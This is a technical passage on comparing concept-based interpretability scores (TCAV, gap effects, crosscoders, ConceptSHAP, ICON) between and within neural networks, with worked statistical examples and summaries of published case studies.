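The same approach works for concept scores, with the probe set as a further sample to redraw. The analyst should choose the score, the layers and the concepts beforehand, and then:

1. Train several networks of each architecture on the same data, changing only the seed.
2. Redraw the positive examples, the negative examples and the test inputs with replacement, keeping matched pairs together. Use this same draw in every network.
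3. Compute the concept vector and the score in each network.
4. Redraw the seeds with replacement, separately for each architecture, and subtract one architecture's average score from the other's.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval for the true difference.

Testing every network on the same sample of images makes the difference between their scores less noisy, because an unusual set of striped photographs tends to shift all the scores in the same direction. Suppose variation between samples gives each of two networks' scores a standard deviation of 0.06, and the scores have a correlation of 0.8 when the networks share a sample. The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.06 × √(2 − 1.6) = 0.038. With separate samples it would be 0.085.

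Seeds should be drawn separately for each network because seed 3 of a ResNet is unrelated to seed 3 of a transformer. They should be paired only when both networks share a starting point, such as one pretrained model before and after an intervention. If the analyst fine-tunes each pretrained model several times, each model's scores should be averaged first, since runs from the same pretrained model aren't independent.

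The gap effect suits this procedure better than the TCAV score because noise in the vector averages out over the draws, whereas it pulls the TCAV score towards 0.5.

Suppose a ResNet and a vision transformer both recognise zebras, and the gap effect of stripes on the log-odds is 0.90 in the ResNet and 0.75 in the transformer. The difference is 0.15, with a standard error of 0.04 estimated by redrawing the photographs, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.23. The difference is real for these two networks. The analyst then trains four more networks of each type.

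| Training seed | ResNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| **Mean** | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| **Standard deviation** | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The ResNets range from 0.62 to 1.08, a spread three times as large as the original difference. The averages differ by only 0.05. The standard error of that difference, estimated from the variation across seeds, is √(0.18²/5 + 0.18²/5), or about 0.11. With so few seeds, the 95% interval extends 2.3 standard errors each way, from −0.21 to 0.31, so the data don't show which architecture depends more on stripes.

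More photographs wouldn't change this. If sampling the photographs contributes a standard error of 0.03 to the difference between the averages, including it widens the interval only to −0.22 to 0.32. More seeds would help, but the analyst would need about two dozen per architecture to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.15.

With five seeds, the bootstrap interval would also be too narrow, at roughly −0.15 to 0.25. Resampling five values understates their variance by a fifth and doesn't account for the uncertainty in estimating that variance. The t-based interval above is safer for fewer than about ten seeds.

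Retraining is often impossible, especially for large models. The analyst can still compare the two finished networks, but shouldn't attribute the difference to their architectures. If one architecture was trained with several seeds and the other only once, Sellam and colleagues recommend reporting where the single network's value falls in the distribution of the others. In the example, a single transformer at 0.75 would lie well inside the range of the ResNets.

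### Correcting for many concepts

Profiles usually cover many concepts, and each one tested adds another chance of a false positive. If two architectures don't differ on any of 20 concepts and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one difference appears significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The correction by Kim and colleagues accounts for only two hypotheses, however many concepts the analyst tests.

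A Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 20 concepts, the threshold becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so the analyst reports 99.75% intervals and counts a difference as established only if its interval excludes zero. These wider intervals require more bootstrap draws, because only about one draw in 1,000 lies beyond each end, compared with about 12 in 10,000.

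*ICON decomposition* applies such a correction to models trained on five overlapping splits of medical data. Because the splits share participants, their p-values aren't independent, and combining them would overstate the certainty. An effect counts as significant only if the largest of the five p-values is below the corrected threshold, which was 0.05/6 for one group of six tests. The same caution applies to repeated draws from one pool of striped photographs.

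The number of tests includes every layer and class for which the analyst might have reported a difference. Testing 20 concepts at three layers requires 60 tests, which lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0008. Choosing a short list of concepts in advance therefore makes real differences easier to detect.

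## Comparing one concept between networks

The best test of a comparison between networks is a case where the right answer is known. Kim and colleagues built one from photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into it. A network could learn to recognise a cab from the picture, from the word "cab", or from both. They trained four networks, each on a version of the data in which random words, such as "rabbit", replaced a different share of the correct captions, from none to all.

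Each network was tested on photographs without captions, which should lower its accuracy only if it had relied on the captions rather than the pictures. Two concept vectors were then computed for each class, one from its photographs and one from captions surrounded by shuffled pixels.

For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture however reliable the captions were, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score in all of them. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the TCAV score of the picture concept rose as the captions became less reliable. Saliency maps did not convey this reliance on the picture. When 50 people used them to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

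The experiment supports using TCAV scores to detect large differences in what networks rely on. It included only one network for each level of caption noise, so it doesn't show whether the scores could detect a difference smaller than the variation between training seeds. The reference is also incomplete, because a network that recognises cabs without captions might still change its answer if a cab were captioned "cucumber". Swapping the captions would measure dependence on them directly.

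### Two graders of spoken English

Audits of working systems rarely have such a reference. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (Labroo, Qian and Knill, 2026) compares two networks that grade the spoken English of second-language learners from 0 to 6. One builds on BERT and receives only a transcript, while the other builds on Whisper, a speech recognition model, and also receives the recording. Their grades correlated about equally well with those of human examiners, at 0.76 for BERT and 0.79 for Whisper.

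A fair grade should depend on a speaker's proficiency, not their gender or first language. Labroo and colleagues therefore included concepts such as "at least A2", an elementary level on the European scale, to check that their method finds a dependence that should exist.

The table gives results for two layers in each network's head, the final part, which computes the grade. Accuracy is the average of the accuracies for speakers with and without the concept, so guessing gives 50%. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine between the concept vector and the gradient of the grade, averaged over speakers. A value of 1 means no influence, and a value below 1 means that more of the concept raises the grade.

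| Layer | Width | Accuracy: A2 | Gender | Dutch | Cosine distance: A2 | Gender | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first head layer | 600 | 88.1% | 57.4% | 66.2% | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| BERT, second head layer | 20 | 87.4% | 51.8% | 65.6% | 0.46 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Whisper, head input | 2,048 | 91.8% | 85.0% | 88.5% | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| Whisper, after ReLU | 64 | 88.8% | 61.8% | 70.5% | 0.89 | 1.04 | 0.89 |

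Gender is much easier to read from Whisper's head input than from BERT's first layer, which makes sense because a voice reveals more about gender than a transcript does. But the cosine distance for gender in Whisper is 1.02, so the grade hardly depends on it. An auditor who looked only at how easily gender can be read would have suspected Whisper, either wrongly or at least for a bad reason.

The size of the gap in recoverability is less certain because the accuracies are for the training set, and training accuracy is weak evidence of recoverability in a wide layer. The layer has 2,048 units and only 1,256 speakers have a known gender, so part of the 85.0% could come from the layer's width.

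Dutch speakers scored 0.82 points higher than the others on average, so the vector for "Dutch" probably points partly towards proficiency. Labroo and colleagues take this gap into account when interpreting the sensitivity. Comparing Dutch speakers with others who received the same human grades would keep most of the difference in proficiency out of the vector. Gender doesn't have this problem, since men and women both averaged 3.69.

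### What the cosines can support

Labroo and colleagues conclude that BERT's grade is more sensitive to proficiency than Whisper's, and that BERT's sensitivity increases in layers closer to its output. Both conclusions come from comparing cosines across layers of very different widths. To make layers and models comparable, the researchers multiply each concept vector by the average length of the layer's activations. This scaling does not change the cosine, because a cosine does not depend on the length of either vector.

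The cosine between a fixed gradient and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√m in a layer of m units, as shown in the discussion of layer width. For the A2 concept, the cosine in BERT's second layer is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54. The standard deviation there is 1/√20 = 0.224, so the cosine is 2.4 standard deviations from zero. The cosine at Whisper's head input is only 0.17, but the standard deviation there is 1/√2,048 = 0.022, so the cosine is 7.7 standard deviations from zero. Measuring the cosines in standard deviations therefore ranks Whisper above BERT, which reverses their order by raw cosine.

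The next table applies the same calculation to the other values. A negative number means that the concept lowers the grade.

| Layer | A2 | Gender | Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first head layer | 4.7 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| BERT, second head layer | 2.4 | −0.5 | 2.1 |
| Whisper, head input | 7.7 | −0.9 | 1.8 |
| Whisper, after ReLU | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

BERT's sensitivity to proficiency now declines instead of growing, and its growing sensitivity to Dutch disappears. The finding about gender still holds because every value is within one standard deviation of zero, including the 1.11 in BERT's second layer, which Labroo and colleagues describe as a very slight sensitivity against women.

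Whisper's value of 7.7 standard deviations does not show that it depends more on proficiency than BERT does, because standard deviations measure how unusual a cosine is, not how strongly the grade responds. BERT's second layer has 20 units, so even a vector exactly parallel to the gradient would be only √20 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations from zero. The value also drops from 7.7 to 0.9 between two neighbouring layers of the Whisper grader.

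A random direction is also an imperfect baseline because activations vary unevenly across directions and networks respond to some directions much more than to others. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured the differences in response in four language models. Most of the output's sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the layer's width. Concept vectors computed as a difference of means had 90% more effect on the output than random directions, whether or not that effect favoured the concept.

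If the gradient and all plausible concept vectors in Whisper's head input lie within 50 of its 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√50 = 0.14. Whisper's cosine of 0.17 is then only 1.2 standard deviations from zero, which puts BERT ahead again. If BERT's value stays at 2.4 standard deviations, Whisper leads only if its layer has more than about 200 effective dimensions, and nobody has measured that number.

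Averaging over speakers causes an error in the other direction. If the gradient at Whisper's head input differs between speakers, the average cosine for a random direction has a standard deviation below 1/√m, so the true baseline would be narrower and the 7.7 too low.

Repeating the whole procedure in each layer with shuffled concept labels for the same speakers gives a better baseline. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) makes a related correction by subtracting the value for a control task from the value for the concept. *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) builds the baseline into the score by counting the inputs for which the output is more sensitive to the concept than to a random concept. Both corrections help separate a concept from chance, but neither puts the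 concept's strength on a common scale.

The gap effect is the natural measure of strength here because both graders produce marks from 0 to 6. It would estimate how many marks the grade changes when the activation moves from the average for speakers below A2 to the average for speakers at or above A2. Any difference between the graders couldn't be attributed to architecture alone, because they receive different inputs, and Labroo and colleagues trained the BERT grader themselves but used a ready-made Whisper grader.

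### Forty-eight skin-lesion models

Comparing networks from different hospitals also requires choosing whose images to use. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues produced 48 networks that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles by training 16 architectures on each of three collections of skin photographs (BCN, HAM and MSK). They used a fourth collection to compute vectors for eight concepts from a dermatologists' checklist, such as irregular streaks. They then measured every network's TCAV scores on the images of all three training collections.

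To summarise the scores, they introduced the *concept detection score*, which averages the TCAV scores of several concepts after replacing a score T with 1 − T wherever a concept should count against the class. A value of 1 means that every concept influences the class in the direction dermatologists expect.

The choice of test images had little effect on the medians, which differed between test collections by 0.022 on average and by 0.054 at most. Some individual networks showed larger differences, up to 0.238. Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that knowledge of concepts carries over to new image sources, even though accuracy often doesn't.

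Part of this stability may come from the method. The concept vectors were the same for all test images, and the layer came directly after the main convolutional part of the network. If only weighted sums followed that layer, a TCAV score would be identical on every set of images, whatever the network had learned. The closer a network is to that case, the less we can infer from the result about new image sources. Making a finite change to the input, such as adding irregular streaks, would be a stricter test.

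The average also hides differences between networks, so anyone choosing between them needs the separate scores. For example, a network that scores 1.0 for streaks and 0.4 for pigment has the same concept detection score, 0.7, as a network with those two scores swapped.

The training data made a clearer difference to the scores than the test images did. Networks trained on MSK consistently had the lowest median scores. But MSK has only 1,847 images of the two classes, while the other collections have more than 4,600 each, so the cause could be the smaller amount of data rather than the hospital or the camera.

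### Comparisons of language models

The measurement can matter about as much as the model, as both LIBERTy's comparison of five models and newer work on language models show. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) compares how models judge the same stories when a question names one of two contrasting evaluative terms. Results correlated at 0.82 when only the pair of terms changed and at 0.72 when only the model changed. Someone who used one wording for each concept could therefore mistake an effect of wording for a difference between models. Using several wordings per concept, and the same ones for every model, reduces this risk.

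The choice of score has a similar effect. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how much each token (a word or word fragment) in 100 documents influences the output of 16 models from six families. The rank correlation between two models was 0.63 when influence was measured by the length of the gradient, but only 0.48 when it was measured by gradient times input. These scores are for single tokens rather than concepts, but many concept scores are based on the same two formulas.

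Shafran and Geva explain why one concept vector can have very different effects in two models. They measure a concept by the total probability of the words that express it. For a small step along the vector v, the change in that probability is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv).

Here Jv lists the resulting changes in the logits of all words, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for the rest. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. The first factor, *capacity*, is large if the step changes the output at all. The second, *responsiveness*, depends on how likely the concept's words already are. The third, *alignment*, is positive if the step favours those words over others.

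Responsiveness alone can create a gap between models. If the concept's words have a total probability q, the responsiveness is σ(r) = √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.1 when q is 0.01. Two models with these values of q but equal capacity and alignment would therefore differ fivefold in the effect on probability. In tests on 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it.

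Shafran and Geva also restricted classifier vectors to the directions with the highest capacity. This improved steering (adding the vector to the activations to make the model express the concept) by a median of 118% in Gemma but only 17% in Llama. The classifiers' median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary classifier vectors seem to miss more of what influences the output in Gemma than in Llama, so using them to compare the two models could understate Gemma's dependence on a concept relative to Llama's.

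### Concepts missing from the list

The methods described so far require the analyst to know which concepts to test. If one network relies on a concept the analyst didn't test, the two networks' sensitivity profiles can look identical. Several other methods search for such concepts by decomposing the activations of both networks.

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) describes a method called RSVC, which cuts photographs of one class into patches and approximates a network's activations on them as A ≈ UW. Each row of W is a direction that stands for a concept, and U lists how strongly each patch activates each concept. The experiments use ten concepts per class. A linear regression then predicts one network's column of U for a concept from the other network's activations. If the predicted and actual strengths correlate poorly,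 the second network has no linear counterpart of the concept. The analyst has to name the concept by looking at the patches that activate it most.

Kondapaneni and colleagues tested RSVC on a known difference by training two ResNet18 networks to recognise birds. In the first network's training data, a pink square appeared on 70% of the photographs of one duck species, the common eider. In the second's, it appeared on half of all photographs regardless of species, so it did not help identify the species. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network that the second network's activations could not predict (the correlation was about 0), although other concepts still matched well. Both networks were about 34% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

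On ordinary photographs, they found a ResNet50 concept for barbells that responds to hands lifting the bar. The regression predicting its strength from a small vision transformer responded too strongly to weight plates and too weakly to people. To check whether such mismatches affect decisions, they replaced the actual strengths in U with the predicted ones, rebuilt the activations and ran the rest of the network. Worse predictions changed the output more for important concepts but hardly changed it for unimportant ones. Most of the difference between networks came from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, not from concepts that one network lacked entirely.

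*Sparse autoencoders* can search for many more concepts at once. A sparse autoencoder converts an activation into a long list of numbers, mostly zeros, and reconstructs the activation from that list. Ideally, each entry in the list, called a *latent*, corresponds to one concept. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one list of 6,144 latents shared by three vision models, DinoV2, SigLIP and a ViT. At each training step, the program encodes one model's activations and tries to reconstruct those of all three.

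To find latents that belong to one model, they count how often each latent is active when the program encodes each model's activations. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three models' shares of the total, the *firing entropy* is

−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃) / ln 3.

The entropy of a latent's use across the three models is 1 if all three use it equally, 0.63 if two use it equally and the third never does, and 0 if only one uses it. More than 1,000 latents had entropy near 1, and a second group was near 0.6. Among the few with low entropy, some were active only for DinoV2 and responded to perspective, such as lines converging towards a vanishing point.

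The small number of such latents doesn't show that the models share nearly all their concepts, because training favours shared concepts by rewarding latents that help to reconstruct all three models' activations. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) goes further and selects the same latents for every model on each input, which raises its measure of alignment from 0.22 for the universal autoencoder to 0.80. But in its main version every latent is used for all models or for none, so the method can't reveal a concept that only one model has. The high agreement is partly a result of the design, as it was for GCAV's fused vectors.

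*Crosscoders* are the version of this idea most often used for language models. Both models share one list of latents, but each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model. If the vector for one model has length zero, the latent seems to belong only to the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this sign is often wrong. The original training objective penalises each latent by its strength times the sum of its two vector lengths. The penalty can shrink one vector to zero even though the concept is weakly present in that model. It also costs the same to represent a shared concept with one latent as with two separate ones:

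f(|d₁| + |d₂|) = f(|d₁| + 0) + f(0 + |d₂|),

where f is the strength and d₁ and d₂ are the two decoder vectors. In the second case, a shared concept looks like two exclusive ones.

*Latent scaling* checks whether a latent that seems exclusive to one model also exists in the other. It finds the multiple of the latent that best fits each model's activations. If the best multiple for the other model is nearly as large, the concept exists in both. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training, many of the 3,176 latents that seemed exclusive to the chat model turned out to exist in both. Crosscoders that keep only the strongest latents in each batch of text, instead of penalising vector lengths, largely avoided this problem. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adopts this variant for the same reason.

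Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, applied the method to models with different architectures. They reserved some latents for each model, which makes concepts exclusive to one model easier to find but usually increases false alarms. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a latent in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Strengthening or weakening the Qwen latent changed Qwen's answers on politically sensitive topics but had almost no effect in Llama. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found a latent that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text, a difference they hadn't expected.

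Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, and the results varied between training runs. The latent for party agreement appeared in all five runs and the one for American exceptionalism in four. Jiralerspong and Bricken also stress that a direction can be exclusive to one network even when the concept is not. Llama may well represent agreement with the party in some other form.

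These methods are therefore best for extending the list of concepts. After naming a candidate, such as hands lifting a barbell, an analyst collects a probe set for it and measures its effect in both networks, as with any other concept.

### Explaining a gap

Suppose the effect of stripes on the difference between the zebra and horse logits is 2.0 in network A and 0.5 in network B, and the gap is larger than sampling noise. Network B may not encode stripes, or it may encode them in a form that a concept vector misses. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* mentions using a kernel classifier in such cases, which extends the method by learning a curved region of the activation space instead of a single direction. This classifier can also fit noise, so the analyst should test it on held-out images and compare it with one trained on shuffled labels.

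Sparse autoencoders are a less reliable check here. In the speech-grading study, they made concepts easier to read but pushed most of the sensitivities towards zero. For Dutch, the cosine distance rose from 0.52 to 0.92 in BERT's second layer and stayed at 0.96 in Whisper's head input. Someone comparing only the values obtained with the autoencoders would have concluded that the two networks were nearly alike.

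A difference in output scale can also explain the gap. To check this, the analyst divides all of a network's logits by one number, its *temperature*, chosen so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy on held-out images. If the temperature is 2 for A and 0.5 for B, A's effect becomes 2.0/2 = 1.0 and B's becomes 0.5/0.5 = 1.0, so the gap disappears.

If B is worse than A at recognising zebras, it may depend less on every useful concept. A quick check is to compare the effects on photographs that both networks classify correctly, but those photographs tend to be easy. A better check is to compare B with a version of A saved earlier in training, when A was only as accurate as B.

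More than one explanation can be true at once, so a positive result for one doesn't rule out the others.

| Explanation for B's smaller effect | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| B does not encode the concept | Train linear and kernel classifiers at several layers and test them on held-out examples; change the concept in the input | No classifier beats its shuffled-label control, and B's output does not change |
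| B encodes the concept nonlinearly | Compare linear and kernel classifiers on the same held-out examples; change the concept in the input | Only the kernel classifier succeeds, and B's output changes more than the vector predicts |
| B encodes the concept but does not use it | Measure held-out recoverability, then change the concept in many inputs | The concept is readable, but B's output hardly changes |
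| The networks have different output scales | Fit a temperature for each network on held-out labels and recompute the effects | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| The networks differ in accuracy | Compare B with an earlier version of A that is equally accurate, and use photographs that both classify correctly | The gap shrinks or disappears |

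## Comparing different concepts within one network

An auditor might ask which of several concepts a single network depends on most, for example whether a melanoma classifier depends more on irregular borders or on the rulers that doctors lay beside lesions. Unlike scores from different networks, these scores all come from the same layer and the same training run. But the ranking can still change with how well an analyst can recover each concept, how much it varies in the data and how it correlates with the other concepts.

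### Unequal labels and unequal frequencies

In the melanoma classifier that Nicolson and colleagues studied, the vectors for possible shortcuts, such as rulers and dark corners, were 80 to 90% accurate, while those for medical concepts reached 75% at most. The researchers suspect that the shortcuts are easier to recognise. Noise weakens a vector's score per unit of length, so shortcuts can rank higher for reasons unrelated to what the network uses.

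Labelling errors also weaken a score, and collecting more examples doesn't help. Suppose 20% of the labels for "irregular border" are wrong in each group. An irregular border is then present in 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones, so the concept gap shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 60% of its true size. If an irregular border raises the logit by 2 and a ruler raises it by 1.5, and the ruler labels are perfect, the measured gap effects are 1.2 for the border and 1.5 for the ruler, which reverses their true order.

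Scores based on variance depend on how often a concept appears as well as on the size of its effect. A concept with effect e that appears in a share p of the images adds p(1 − p)e² to the output's variance, if it is independent of the others. Suppose a ruler raises the log-odds of melanoma by 3 and appears in 2% of the photographs, while an irregular border raises them by 1 and appears in half. Rulers then add 0.18 to the variance and borders add 0.25. Variance shares therefore rank borders higher, because borders account for more of the variation across the collection, while gap effects rank rulers higher, because a ruler has the larger effect on a photograph that contains one.

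A continuous concept such as age has no natural pair of values to compare, so the size of its effect depends on the difference chosen. If the log-odds rise by 0.05 per year of age, comparing two groups whose average ages are 10 years apart gives an effect of 0.5, and comparing groups 40 years apart gives 2. Anyone who ranks the effect of age against the effect of rulers has to say which age difference they used.

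### Dividing credit between correlated concepts

Suppose a neuron's activation depends only on concept A, and concept B has a correlation of 0.6 with A. The share of variance one variable explains in another is their squared correlation, so B alone appears to explain 0.6² = 36% of the neuron's variance. Scoring each concept separately gives A 100% and B 36%, even though the activation does not depend on B.

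To make the shares add up to 100%, the analyst needs a rule for dividing the part that both concepts can explain. The best-known rule, from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is to add the concepts one at a time, record how much each increases the explained variance, and average over all possible orders. If A comes first, it adds 100% and B adds nothing. If B comes first, it adds 36% and A adds 64%. The averages are 82% for A and 18% for B. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes the same calculation for linear regression, where two inputs each get half of the common part.

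Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, object that the Shapley rule gives credit to concepts that contribute nothing of their own. They favour a proportional rule. For two concepts, it divides the total in proportion to how much the explanation would lose without each. The table applies five rules to the neuron above and to a second neuron whose activation is 3A + 2B, with A and B scaled to the same spread.

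| Rule | First neuron: A | B | Second neuron: A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Loss when the concept is removed | 0.64 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Equal split (Shapley) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Proportional split | 1.00 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Shared part to the stronger concept | 1.00 | 0 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

For the second neuron, B's share ranges from 13% to 71%, depending on the rule. All five rows describe the same data correctly, so we can't tell from the data which rule is right.

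The choice between an equal and a proportional split matters even for a concept that has almost no influence. Cho and Joseph consider the output x₁ + x₂ + 0.001x₃, where x₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, and x₂ is independent of both. The equal split gives x₃ a share of 0.20, while the proportional split gives it 0.0000005.

If two concepts always occur together, removing either one loses no information, so both get a removal score of zero even when the output depends on them. Splitting the credit equally gives each concept half, even when the network uses only one. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) argues that estimating the importance of one variable among several perfectly correlated ones should be impossible. The analyst needs images in which one concept appears without the other.

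A score of zero for B can also mislead if B causes A, because B may still have a total effect on the output through A. In LIBERTy's nurse interviews, for example, gender can affect the output through department.

### Entangled concept vectors

Correlations in the data also affect the vectors themselves. Nicolson and colleagues call a concept vector *entangled* with a second concept if it also separates examples with that second concept from examples without it. They trained networks on three versions of Elements, their dataset of artificial shapes. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together.

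The cosine between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first network and was slightly positive in the second. In the third, it was close to the similarity between repeated estimates of a single concept's vector.

Even the small association changed the TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the first network, only stripes and triangles had high scores across several layers, but in the second, red had a high score too. The second network still correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that the network uses red for this class.

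Perfect accuracy doesn't quite establish this. Every red shape in the second dataset is a triangle, so red is valid evidence for the class, and the network could use it without needing it. A better test would be to recolour the triangles and measure the change in the logit.

Concepts that exclude each other tend to have vectors with a negative cosine. Suppose every object is red, blue or green, equally often, and blue lowers a logit by 2 while the other colours have no effect. The negative examples for "red" are then half blue and half green, so the gap effect of red is 0 − (−2 + 0)/2 = +1. Green also gets +1, and blue gets −2. The score for red correctly describes the effect of replacing a random other colour with red, but a reader of the ranking would wrongly conclude that the network responds to red.

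Erogullari and colleagues try to disentangle concept vectors after training the network. They fit the vectors for all concepts together and add a penalty based on the squared cosines between them, which pushes them towards right angles. On the CelebA portraits, the vectors became nearly perpendicular with little average loss in how well they separated examples. The change in separation varied by concept, with "pale skin" improving the most and "young" worsening the most.

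The method helped when they used the vectors to remove a shortcut. They put a timestamp on 40% of the portraits of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and a white box on half of the portraits with a timestamp and 10% of those without. A network trained on these images used the timestamp to recognise blond hair. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector from the activations made the network much less accurate on clean images, because the vector also contained other concepts. Removing the perpendicular vector instead gave good accuracy on images with and without timestamps.

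Right angles are a weaker basis for ranking concepts, because they depend on how each neuron's activation is scaled. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we multiply the first neuron's activation by 4 and divide its outgoing weights by 4, the vectors become (4, 1) and (4, −1), which are far from perpendicular, although the network computes the same function. Some concepts may also overlap. A beard and a moustache share the texture of facial hair, and a vector that excludes this texture no longer represents either concept as people understand it.

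### ConceptSHAP and completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, first ask how much of a network's behaviour a set of concepts can account for together. They reduce each activation to a list of *concept scores*, its inner products with the concept vectors, with small values set to zero. A small additional network, g, then tries to rebuild the activation from this list, and the rest of the original network makes a prediction from the result. The *completeness* of the set is

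η = (accuracy from concept scores − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the network − accuracy of guessing).

If the network is 90% accurate, guessing gives 50% and the concept scores give 80%, the completeness is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

*ConceptSHAP* divides the completeness among the m concepts by the Shapley rule. The score of concept i is

s_i = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)!/m!] × [η(S with i) − η(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other concepts and |S| is the number of concepts in S. The weights are equivalent to averaging over all orders. The scores must add up to the completeness of the whole set, so a low total warns the analyst that the list is inadequate.

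ConceptSHAP can give credit to concepts that matter only in combination. Suppose there are m concepts, each present independently with probability one half, and the correct answer is "yes" when an odd number of them are present. Even with all but one of the concepts known, the answer can't be predicted better than by guessing, so every incomplete set has a completeness of 0 and the full set has a completeness of 1. ConceptSHAP therefore gives each concept a score of 1/m. A score based on a single gradient may miss all of them.

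It also gives a positive score to a concept that is merely correlated with a useful one. Suppose concept A alone has a completeness of 0.8, concept B alone has 0.5, and both together have 0.8. Then A scores (0.8 + 0.3)/2 = 0.55 and B scores (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, even though adding B to A does not increase completeness.

A concept's contribution to completeness can differ greatly from its effect on the output, as an example from Yeh and colleagues shows. In a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, they found four concepts with a joint completeness of 0.97. For one concept at a time, they then added five typical phrases to the end of every test review and recorded the average prediction, which was 0.516 without the added phrases.

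| Typical words | ConceptSHAP | Average prediction with phrases added | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "worst", "awful", "waste" | 0.280 | 0.103 | −0.413 |
| "not", "even", "doesn't" | 0.306 | 0.364 | −0.152 |
| "like", "love", "character" | 0.174 | 0.594 | +0.078 |
| "excellent", "perfect", "wonderful" | 0.141 | 0.678 | +0.162 |

The concept with the highest score has only the third-largest effect, and the one with the lowest score has the second-largest. Yeh and colleagues suggest that milder negative words help to identify weakly negative reviews, which open insults don't cover. The milder words would then be valuable for accuracy even though they change the prediction less. This difference may partly explain why ConceptSHAP matched measured effects so poorly in CEBaB and LIBERTy.

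The four scores in the table add up to 0.90 instead of 0.97, possibly because the fit of g is inexact for some sets. Exact scores become impractical for long lists, since 20 concepts form more than a million sets.

### ICON step by step

*ICON decomposition* divides up the variance of a layer's activations instead of the network's accuracy. The method scores all the concepts jointly, together with the *outcome*, the correct answer that the network is supposed to predict. It works as follows:

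1. Label a few hundred held-out images for every concept and for the outcome, and record the layer's activations. Scale every label and every neuron to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Find a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the neurons that have the largest possible covariance, with each set of weights scaled to length one. This technique is called *partial least squares*.
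3. Subtract from the labels whatever their weighted sum accounts for, do the same for the neurons, and look for the next pair of sums. Stop when a new pair contributes less than 1% of the total squared covariance between labels and neurons.
4. For each pair, compute the share of the layer's variance that the labels explain through it, |γ|² Var(h) R² / Var(H). Here h is the weighted sum of neurons, γ lists the slopes of all the neurons on h, R² is the share of h's variance that the labels explain, and Var(H) is the layer's total variance.
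5. Divide this share among the concepts. Order them by their squared weights in the sum of labels, add them to a regression for h in that order, and credit each with the extra variance it explains.
6. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs. Whatever is missing from 100% is the *unexplained share*.

Step 5 is the last rule in the earlier table, which credits the stronger concept with everything it shares with a weaker one. For the neuron that depends only on A, the weights of A and B are proportional to their correlations with the neuron, 1 and 0.6. The rule therefore credits A first, with the full 100%, and B with 0% instead of 36%.

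Including the outcome serves a similar purpose. If a concept merely accompanies melanoma in the test images, the variance it shares with the label "melanoma" is attributed to the label, provided the label has the larger weight. The outcome also acts as a proxy for useful features that nobody has labelled.

The unexplained share can be large because the list lacks a concept or because the layer encodes a listed concept nonlinearly. ICON can't distinguish between these causes. The unexplained share is still a more direct warning than ConceptSHAP's completeness, because it doesn't depend on training a second network.

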